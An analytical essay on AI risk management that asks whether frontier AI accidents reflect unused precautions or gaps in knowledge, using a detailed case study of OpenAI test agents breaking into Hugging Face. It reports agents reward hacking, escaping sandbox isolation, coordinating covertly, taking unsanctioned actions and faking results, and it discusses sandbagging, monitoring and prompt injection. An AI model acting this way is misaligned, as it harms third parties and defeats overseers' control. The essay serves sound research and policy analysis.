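Companies' own promises are also evidence of how much known good practice they have adopted. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each of the 780 scores comes with the passage it was based on, the reasons for it and a suggested improvement, so a company that thinks its score is unfair can find the exact judgment it disputes.

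Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment, meaning safeguards and their monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
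| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero, although companies in other high-risk industries commonly have one.

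One objection to these scores is that the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades of accidents to learn from, while frontier AI companies have not. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they argue that AI companies need to plan further ahead than other industries did, because some of the possible harms would be irreversible and a capable model might hide what it can do. That is a good reason for higher standards, but if AI is so different from aviation, criteria from aviation are less obviously the right ones.

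The objection largely does not apply to the peer ceiling. A company that scores 20% on governance when its competitors' best promises add up to 75% cannot easily argue that no AI company could promise the measures that make up the difference. The comparison does not show that the company could keep those promises, or that keeping them would prevent any harm.

The study measured what companies had written down, and a company's conduct may be better or worse than its framework. The researchers also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They were not entirely independent of the criteria they used, since Siméon Campos, lead author of the paper that supplied the criteria, was also one of the assessors.

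The ceiling is highest for governance and lowest for analysis, the same stage where Ziosi's group found most of the questions without a consensus. The two studies share two authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no authors in common. The pattern is still plausible, because a company can copy a risk committee from a bank, but no other industry has a ready-made method for estimating the chance that a general-purpose model will help somebody cause a disaster.

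### What other experts say about the state of practice

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested frontier models since 2023, also describes practice as unfinished. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, says that AI progress has outpaced several risk management practices, especially because dangers now emerge while developers are still building a model. The institute named the practices it thought the field needed most urgently, and hoped to help establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". Formal standards were therefore some way off, because the field first had to agree on best practice and had barely begun to do so.

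*Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, similarly calls the science of measuring AI safety "still relatively immature". The Forum has an interest in resisting early rules, but AISI has much less of one and agrees.

Experts agree on a good deal. Stelling and colleagues note that many of their criteria include practices that had broad support in a 2023 survey of experts by Schuett and colleagues. The steering committee of Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* included researchers from Canadian, American, Singaporean and Chinese institutions, so discussion of AI safety crosses political borders. But they took part as individuals, and a formal standard would need the agreement of the organisations that have to follow it.

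Expert support for a practice does not show that it works. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the science chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats the effect of company frameworks as uncertain. This uncertainty seems unavoidable, because the oldest framework is only three years old and nobody can compare today's companies with a matched group that never wrote one.

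The law professor Bryan Choi argues that software developers never agreed on what counts as reasonable practice, so a court that tried to judge AI developers by the ordinary practice of careful professionals would have little to compare them against. If he is right, custom may take a long time to settle, because programmers still haven't agreed after several decades.

Choi's argument is strongest when the complaint is general, for example that a program should have had fewer bugs. It matters less when someone left out a specific, cheap measure. The court in the tug case did not need a settled custom to decide that a working radio was worth having, and a judge could reason the same way about a laboratory where a stolen password opened every file.

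### Four measures compared

Expert agreement and evidence of effectiveness vary so much between measures that a single verdict on AI safety would be of little use. The table covers the four measures that come up in nearly every discussion of severe risk, and applies to each the five questions that were more informative than a code in the earlier cases.

| Question, as of December 2026 | Testing for dangerous capabilities before release | Protecting model weights | Thresholds that trigger a halt | Assurance that a model is aligned |
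|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had anyone recognised the hazard? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is there evidence of effectiveness? | Good for finding some dangers, poor for ruling them out | Good against ordinary thieves, doubtful against states | Little on where to set them, and disputed if one company halts alone | No reliable method |
| Could a developer know of it and afford it? | Yes, though realistic tests are slow and expensive | Yes for the basics | Yes for a short halt, disputed for a long one | There is nothing ready to adopt |
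| Is it specific enough to check? | Whether a test took place, but not easily whether it was thorough | Mostly | Rarely | No |
| Do competent people agree? | On testing, but not on methods | On the basics | On having thresholds, but not on their level | On the need, but not on a method |

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Evaluators test for a dangerous ability by giving a model tasks, tools and several attempts, then comparing its performance with the company's threshold.

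A model that passes the threshold in a test has the ability, as long as it did not cheat, but a model may fail only because it had too little time or the wrong tools. AISI has found that letting AI agents use more computing power in a test changes their measured capability. In July 2026 it reported cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in November that tests with a single prompt may miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A user might get harmful advice by changing the context a little at a time.

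A safety test prevents harm only if somebody acts on the results, and there is some evidence that companies do. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that recent models had crossed thresholds related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which had triggered stronger safeguards under their developers' own frameworks.

Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's investigators concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring worked. AISI has since disclosed that agents in one of its own routine cyber tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. These incidents are a reason to run dangerous tests in better isolation rather than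 abandon them, but they show that "test before release" doesn't fully describe the precaution.

Testing before release also comes too late for some dangers. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, outside evaluators have mostly examined models through external interfaces before deployment, but the risks also depend on how companies use and govern their models internally. GovAI recommended giving independent evaluators access much like an employee's, with continuous assessments and detailed reports at least every three months. The heads of several companies had recently promised to host such evaluators.

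Outside testers can examine only what companies show them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot legally compel companies to share models, though they credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. In September 2026, reports said that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. By October, AISI was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express).

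A developer that released a very capable model without testing it for dangerous abilities would be skipping a precaution that everyone in the industry knows about. If the developer had instead run a reasonable test that missed the danger, an investigator would have to find out whether a better method was available at the time.

### Protecting the weights

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* showed that nearly every framework covers the theft of model weights. Most of the basic precautions against it are older than frontier AI. Companies have long limited who can open a valuable file, required a second form of identification, and kept logs of who copied what. Ziosi and colleagues left security measures out of their review, so the absence of weight protection from the 39 questions does not mean the problem is solved.

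The evidence for basic security measures comes from other kinds of computing, but it should transfer well, because a thief who wants model weights has to get past many of the same protections as one who wants customer records. It is less certain to transfer when the thief is a patient government with a large budget. The model itself may also be a threat, and Stelling and colleagues count preventing it from copying itself out of the company's systems as part of the same task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The tests measured skills that a model would need to escape, but the rise doesn't mean that a model could escape from a well-guarded company.

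Protecting the weights does not prevent misuse by paying customers, and its benefit may be short-lived. In 2026 AISI compared leading models on cyber tasks and found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Even perfect weight security may therefore keep a given level of hacking ability from becoming widely available for only about half a year. That delay could still be valuable if defenders use it to fix their systems.

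If criminals stole a model's weights because an employee's password was enough to reach them, the company would have lacked a known precaution, and an inspector could confirm that from its records. If a foreign intelligence service stole them using a flaw that nobody else knew about, the theft would look much more like a knowledge gap, unless the company had ignored another measure that would have stopped it.

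### Thresholds that trigger a halt

Stelling and colleagues describe an ideal threshold as a pair of measurements, one of danger and one of protection. If danger reaches a set level, protection must reach a set level too, or the company halts. Danger might be measured by how much of a weapon-making process a model can guide a novice through, and protection by how long it takes an expert to get round the safeguards.

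AISI has found ways round the safeguards of every system it has tested, but for certain malicious requests, the effort experts needed differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. A company that insisted on unbreakable safeguards would never release anything, but there is no agreed method for deciding whether a fortyfold increase in effort is enough.

Most frameworks are also vague about pausing development. Companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for a decision this serious, and often don't say who would make it. Stelling's group also found cases where a company had weakened a commitment without a clear justification.

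Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge in February 2026 is the most revealing case. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's 34%, the highest score, dates from December 2025, so it applies to the policy before the change.

One reading is that competition led Anthropic to abandon a precaution that it understood well enough to write down. Anthropic knew of the measure and could have kept its promise, though at a competitive disadvantage. If a model that the old policy would have held back then caused a disaster, the disaster would be an adoption failure on this reading.

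The other reading is that an unconditional pause by one company doesn't reduce the risk much. If less careful competitors caught up while Anthropic waited, the world might be no safer, or even less safe. On this view, the precaution that would work is a halt by all the leading companies, and any adoption failure is the fault of the industry and the governments that could have coordinated a halt.

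These readings differ on how much a lone pause changes what competitors do and how dangerous their models would be, an empirical question on which there is little evidence. The argument against pausing alone is convenient for a company that would prefer not to pause, and anyone in a race can use it. But it isn't obviously wrong, and it applies much less to a halt that prevents a specific accident inside the company's own systems, because a competitor's progress does not make that accident more likely.

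OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that the company pauses internal training and holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. This is evidence that a leading developer can stop for a while. It is weaker evidence for thresholds, because OpenAI tightened its requirements only after the Hugging Face break-in, and a threshold should ideally take effect before the first accident.

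### Assurance that a model is aligned

Assurance of alignment means good evidence that a model pursues the aims its developer intended, even when nobody is watching and in situations that nobody tested. The hazard of misalignment is well recognised, and recent incidents have made it easier to see. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. A month later AISI published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack in the institute's own incident.

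OpenAI wrote in November that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". This admission is good evidence because a company has a commercial reason to say the opposite about its products. Stelling and colleagues found that, on the risk of losing control of a model, companies' frameworks mostly described open research directions instead of safeguards the companies could apply.

Ordinary good behaviour is poor evidence of alignment because developers train models largely on human approval. A model can earn approval by doing what people want, or by doing what looks good to the people judging it. Ziosi and colleagues cite flattery of users as a known result of this training. They add that even experts struggle to check a model's work on very hard tasks, such as finding the errors in an advanced proof. A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call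 sandbagging. In December 2025 AISI published a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging, but an investigator could not yet say which of them a careful developer would have used.

Some developers now write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Other industries have long used them, but they work best for mature technologies whose dangers engineers can list. They cannot rule out a danger that nobody has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues warn that relying on safety cases for frontier AI could create a false sense of safety.

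If an accident happened because a model had aims that its developer did not intend and could not have detected, the lack of assurance would be a knowledge gap. The accident could still be a failure to adopt containment, because developers can contain a model without trusting it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI put its models in training behind several barriers and cut the whole computing cluster off from the internet. It also began monitoring most uses of its frontier models, including all internal uses that involve tools. Isolation is an old precaution, so a developer that left a dangerous model with an open connection could not explain the decision by saying that alignment research was unfinished.

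How well containment works is also uncertain. OpenAI concluded from the July incident that it should not rely on containment barriers alone, and it now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of them. This tests the barriers only against current models, so OpenAI will have to repeat the test for each stronger one.

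## Whether it is too early to speak of adoption failure in AI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The incident is a good test case because OpenAI later published a detailed account of what its staff had noticed and when. At the time of the break-in, general guidance on computer security was well established, but the American government had not yet issued guidance on testing AI agents.

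### The written practice in July 2026

NIST's general security guidance applied to OpenAI as much as to any other organisation with computers to protect. It covers precautions such as giving each user only the access they need, separating networks, watching for intrusions and planning how to respond to them. OpenAI had also signed the European code, but its provisions on model behaviour are mostly examples to choose from.

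The federal practices for training and evaluating AI agents appeared on 16 October, three months after the break-in. They concern incidents in which the AI system is the source, whereas in an ordinary security incident, according to the National Law Review, a computer system is the target. An investigator could use the practices to show what experts thought in October, but not what anyone expected of OpenAI in July.

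California's SB 53 was in force, but it let OpenAI choose its own precautions and may not have required the company to report the break-in, though OpenAI disclosed its role anyway. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as an injury, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The fourth concerns a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and Arnold and Llerena doubted that the break-in met every part of that description.

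If the precondition claim is right, an investigator could therefore speak of an adoption failure only where the general security guidance had already called for the missing precaution.

### What OpenAI had left undone

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". It said it had deliberately switched off its product safeguards so that it could measure how well the models could hack. Five weeks later, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it acknowledged that it had not extended its product safeguards to all its internal evaluations.

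One of the missing safeguards was chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works and alerts staff to anything dangerous. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents this way, but not the evaluations that led to the break-in.

The wish to measure the models' full ability explains only part of this. Evaluators can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to, so they have to remove its refusals. But a monitor that alerts staff doesn't make the model worse at hacking, so OpenAI could have run one without spoiling the test.

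OpenAI also had several warnings. The table combines the company's account with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which describes the alert of 27 June.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the message board existed |
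| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents put an internal service out of action | The security team rebuilt the service, and evaluations resumed |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity | Staff began stopping the evaluations, and the next day they linked the agents to the break-in |

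The main break-in happened over the weekend of 11 July, more than a week before OpenAI linked it to its own test. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), security expert Jake Williams called the failure to add monitoring after the early signs "nothing short of negligence".

Unlike the staff on call in June, Williams knew the outcome, so before agreeing with him an investigator would want to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. But hindsight doesn't explain why the team that saw the problem in May and the leaders who dealt with the outage in July had such different information. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

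There is some evidence that monitoring would have worked. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring system it was using in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But by then OpenAI had studied the incident and tuned its monitors to the kinds of behaviour it had found, so the monitors of early July might have raised the alarm later or not at all. Still, even a cruder monitor would have had something to detect, because the agents were often frank in their written reasoning, and one noted that its attack on Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised.

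The lapse in isolating the test is harder to judge. OpenAI had tested the environment, and the agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws, which suggests a knowledge gap. But security engineers use several independent barriers because they expect some component to have an unknown flaw. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a SANS Internet Storm Center commentary for security professionals, called the escape "a classic containment failure" and said its main lessons predated the incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* took a similar view, saying that isolation, strong authentication and limited access "remain as vital as ever" and that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust.

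The older guidance may not have been enough by itself. According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to convene a group on monitoring and containing capable agents, which suggests the agency thinks there is more to work out. Still, a second barrier between the test and the internet was a known precaution, and OpenAI added stronger ones within weeks.

The missing monitoring is the clearer adoption failure, but it is also harder to reconcile with the claim that an adoption failure requires a codified standard. General guidance recommends watching for intrusions, but no agreed standard required a developer to read its models' reasoning during a test. OpenAI knew of the precaution, had built it and was using it on other work. The company was evidently able to extend it, since it did so after the incident.

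### The models' own conduct

Why the agents tried to break in at all is a separate question. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much an alignment failure as a security failure, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

The agents were trying to cheat on their test by finding the answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, earning a reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI published an example ten years ago, in which a program playing a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same points instead of finishing the race. The hazard was therefore well known, but it has not been fully fixed. OpenAI says that it has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but that some still occur as tasks become more complex.

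The company later found that one of its training runs had made the problem worse. Cheating became more common during the run, and some of it earned rewards, which teaches a model to cheat again.

The design of the test may have contributed too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The test's creators had already suggested that some tasks might be impossible. Removing such tasks, or letting agents give up on them, seems an obvious precaution now, but the link between unsolved tasks and dangerous behaviour only became clear in the investigation. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely when a task is broken, but it is too early to know how well this works.

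A partial remedy also seems to have been available already. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI measured this after the incident, so it is poor evidence of what anyone knew in early July. Some risk would also remain, because if one run in ten had led to an attack before, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about ten attacks in a test of 10,000 runs.

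Some agents that found the message board recognised what the others were doing and refused to join in. Nobody has shown how to make all of them refuse, and researchers are still trying to establish the causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with enough access to run the models and analyse their training data.

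Nobody knew how to build agents that would reliably not attack Hugging Face, so the models' conduct was largely the result of a knowledge gap. But the break-in as a whole was probably an adoption failure, because monitoring would probably have worked and OpenAI knew of it. If a future model defeated good isolation and good monitoring, a break-in caused by the same misconduct would not be an adoption failure.

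### The case that the label is premature

One incident cannot settle whether the label "adoption failure" suits frontier AI generally. Some people think the field is too young for it. Karnofsky (2024) gives the most useful account of why in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, although he does not discuss adoption failure as such. He describes AI risk management as still in its infancy and thinks it could easily take decades to mature.

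Karnofsky compares AI with older industries. American nuclear regulators estimate the chance of one defined kind of accident, damage to the reactor core. Drug regulators ask for studies of a drug's effects on health measures chosen beforehand. AI, by contrast, could affect almost anything that a human mind can do, and many of its risks are speculative. To manage just the risk that AI will help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, a developer would want to know which stages of the work it could help with, which people it could help, how much difference it would make, and which safeguards would stop them. He argues that good answers may not be available until dangerous systems exist.

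If Karnofsky is right, a company's departure from today's written practices is weak evidence that it ignored something known to work, because the practices are first drafts. Still, he rejects delaying either AI or its regulation until risk management is mature. He wants companies to issue early practices, notice the problems and keep revising, much as they do with their products. He suggests that critics pay less attention to the lack of rigour and more to how often companies revise their policies and whether they list and eventually settle the open questions.

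This gives an investigator something to check even in an immature field. If a company published a policy in 2024, learned of its weaknesses and left it unchanged for two years, it would have neglected a step it could have taken. The investigator would still need evidence that this made a particular accident more likely.

Karnofsky's argument also now holds better for some risks than for others. In December 2024 he could write that there were no case studies of the hypothetical systems people feared. By late 2026 there were dozens of recorded incidents of agents exceeding their limits, and investigators had examined at least one in depth. The argument is still strong for biological weapons, where there are not yet any case studies.

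Others doubt that any known method would make much more capable systems safe. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent system built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone, and they want governments to stop its development. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, expresses a milder doubt. Herbert-Voss worked there on what would happen once models could cheat their way through the infrastructure around them, and calls this "a really difficult problem to defend against" in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

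On these views, a disaster with such a system could still be an adoption failure, not just a knowledge gap. Nobody has to build a system that nobody knows how to make safe, and not building it would have prevented the disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares could say that the world had a working precaution and declined to use it.

Taken too far, this reasoning would turn every accident into an adoption failure, since not building a bridge would always prevent its collapse. When a bridge fails for a reason nobody knew about when it was built, investigators do not normally treat the decision to build it as a failure to take a precaution. Doing so makes more sense when people had recognised a grave danger, knew they had no remedy and went ahead. The disaster Yudkowsky and Soares predict would fit that description if they are right about the danger, but many AI researchers disagree with them, and that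 disagreement would matter in assigning blame.

Evidence on existing safeguards gives the doubters some support. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm. One of their examples is prompt injection, in which an attacker gets round a model's safeguards with specially written inputs, such as instructions hidden in material the model reads. The success rates that developers reported for these attacks had fallen over time, but skilled attackers given ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. If criminals succeeded with such an attack against a company that had installed the best defences available, "adoption failure" would be the wrong term.

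### The case that known measures already go unused

The opposing view is that companies are leaving out measures they already understand. Much of the evidence for this view concerns promises the companies did not visibly keep.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored leading AI companies on the voluntary commitments they made in 2023. The lowest average, 22.9%, was for the security of model weights, and even the best companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, scored only 66.7%. The researchers found this especially worrying because so many governments' AI policies include weight security.

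These scores depend heavily on what companies disclose. The researchers accepted that complete openness about security could weaken it, so companies have good reason to withhold details. A company with excellent protection could therefore get a poor score, so low scores are weak evidence that model weights would be easy to steal.

The commitment on third-party reporting averaged 34.4%, and secrecy explains this low score much less well than the previous one. The commitment was mainly about paying outsiders who report flaws, and a company gains nothing by hiding such a reward, because people won't claim a reward they don't know about. The low score therefore probably means that some companies had done little.

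The promises that companies made in Seoul in 2024 are easier to check. By November 2025, eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published the safety frameworks they had promised, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Publishing a document takes little effort, and these companies had already agreed to do it, so the field's immaturity does not excuse them. But how much safety frameworks reduce harm is uncertain, so this is better evidence that companies broke promises than that they failed to apply effective precautions.

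The signatories had also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. The institute's campaigning for stricter limits on AI is a reason to check its judgments, but reporters have separately documented Anthropic's change.

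Companies apply some precautions before anyone has proved them necessary. Bengio and colleagues describe how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. The claim that the industry ignores known measures is therefore too sweeping.

A broken promise is also not an adoption failure until it leads to harm, though a regulator has good reason to act sooner. The Hugging Face incident is stronger evidence for this side than any of the scorecards, because it involved a victim, a missing precaution and a company that admitted leaving it out.

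### Whether waiting for consensus rewards delay

If nobody may speak of an adoption failure until the field agrees on a standard, companies that dislike the label have a reason to put off agreement. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell make a related argument about regulation in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They value evidence but argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. They also point out that defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose that governments begin with rules that produce evidence.

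The argument also applies to the claim that an adoption failure requires a codified standard, because AI companies hold much of the evidence and help write the standards. A company could withhold its incident reports, object to a draft standard for lack of evidence, and later deny an adoption failure because no standard existed.

A defender could reply that bad incentives do not make a label true. If nobody knew of a precaution that worked, the failure was not one of adoption, even if the industry benefited from the ignorance. This is a good reply if the claim is about what kind of failure occurred. It is much weaker if the claim is a rule about when investigators may use the label, because people choose such rules partly for their effects, and this rule would have the bad effect of letting the subject of an investigation influence whether investigators can reach a verdict.

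Under ANSI's procedure, a single company cannot block a standard, but the procedure doesn't help if the whole industry never sets up a committee.

Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma because it produces evidence for later rules, but the Hugging Face incident shows a weakness in that plan. Arnold and Llerena argue that the duty to report an incident may not apply until officials know whether it shows a greater risk of catastrophe, which they would learn from the report itself. Arnold and Llerena would require brief reports of a wider range of incidents and keep the heavier duties for the worst ones.

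Governments can also act before deciding whether a failure counts as an adoption failure. A legislature could require monitoring during dangerous tests because it is cheap compared with the harm it might prevent, however it classified the lack of monitoring in July.

### Whether early codes fix weak measures in place

The main argument against an early code is that it might make a poor precaution official. This has happened with welded joints and beta-blockers, and the Hugging Face incident suggests how it could happen in AI.

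If a committee had written a rule in 2025 for testing AI agents that might be good at hacking, the rule would probably have required an environment with no direct internet access, and perhaps a record that the developer had tested that environment. OpenAI's environment would have met both requirements. After the break-in, an investigator who relied on the rule would have found full compliance and blamed a knowledge gap, even though OpenAI had a monitor that it had not switched on.

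The best reply is to make the code easy to correct. Karnofsky's proposal depends on frequent revision, and ANSI's provisional standards lapse within two years unless a committee confirms them. The October federal practices also show how much a later text can improve on earlier ones, since they advise developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. A developer that followed this advice would not rely on a single barrier.

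However, companies can change their own frameworks more quickly than other texts, and the Future of Life Institute's findings suggest that they have used this freedom to weaken promises as well as to improve them. A standards body could let an urgent addition take effect at once, as the FAA does with some airworthiness directives, and require the full procedure for any change that removes a protection.

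The risk of locking in a weak measure also depends on the measure. Limited access and separate networks have long records in other kinds of computing, so requiring them is unlikely to be a mistake. Requiring one particular technique for training models not to cheat would be much riskier, because the evidence for any such technique is new. A code could require the older precautions and offer the newer ones as provisional advice. An investigator could then treat a breach of the requirements as good evidence of an adoption failure, and a departure from the advice as a reason to look further.

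### Companies as authors of their own test

A company that writes the standard also sets the test by which others will judge it. For example, OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, calls its highest level of danger "critical". In hacking, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI has promised that if a model reaches this level, it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

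Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, reports that several outside experts thought the models in the July incident had reached the critical threshold. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought that was the plain reading, but conceded that the wording left room for dispute because it refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the ones involved might not have been severe enough. When Nolan asked whether the models were critical, OpenAI did not answer directly and said it was conducting a review. It paused some training afterwards and kept its largest planned run on hold for a time, which partly matched what the critics wanted, but it did so at its own discretion.

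The two sides had already argued over the framework in February. OpenAI had rated its model GPT-5.3-Codex as high risk for cybersecurity, the level below critical. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released it without keeping its own safety commitments, which Fortune (2026) described as now legally binding in California. OpenAI answered that the extra safeguards against misalignment were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. In July, Johnson pointed out that the models which attacked Hugging Face had worked independently for days, and asked where the safeguards were.

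OpenAI's reading of its own text in February may have been correct, but the same company had written the text, interpreted it and assessed the model against it. Stelling and colleagues found vague commitments throughout the industry, which make it hard to tell whether companies have kept them.

Self-written standards are still useful. Without the published framework, Johnson and the others would have had no definition of "critical" to quote. The framework is also good evidence of what the company knew, as any firm's internal rules are. An investigator can therefore learn a lot from a breach of a self-written standard, but much less from compliance, because the company may have set itself an easy test.

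Self-interest can also lead a company to seek a stricter standard. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 tougher, although it had lobbied against the law the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might partly want to prevent catastrophe, but that a tougher law could also hinder its competitors. A company with thousands of staff can handle paperwork that would put a small rival out of business, even if the rival's product is equally safe. A wish to hinder competitors would not make the proposed rules wrong, but the possibility is a reason to ask for evidence that they reduce harm.

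Outsiders could write the standard instead, but few people outside the companies know enough, and those who do often leave for jobs at the companies or in government. Since working on Singer's report about California's law, one writer has joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has gone to the state office that receives incident reports.

A mixed committee would help, particularly if it included people who are harmed when a precaution is missing. Jessica Hebenstreit, another security expert IANS consulted, criticised OpenAI for not founding and funding a public working group on new practices and controls after the break-in. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI announced its plan for a standards authority with Anthropic and Google. Hugging Face would be an obvious member to add, since it detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems before OpenAI knew that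 its agents were responsible.
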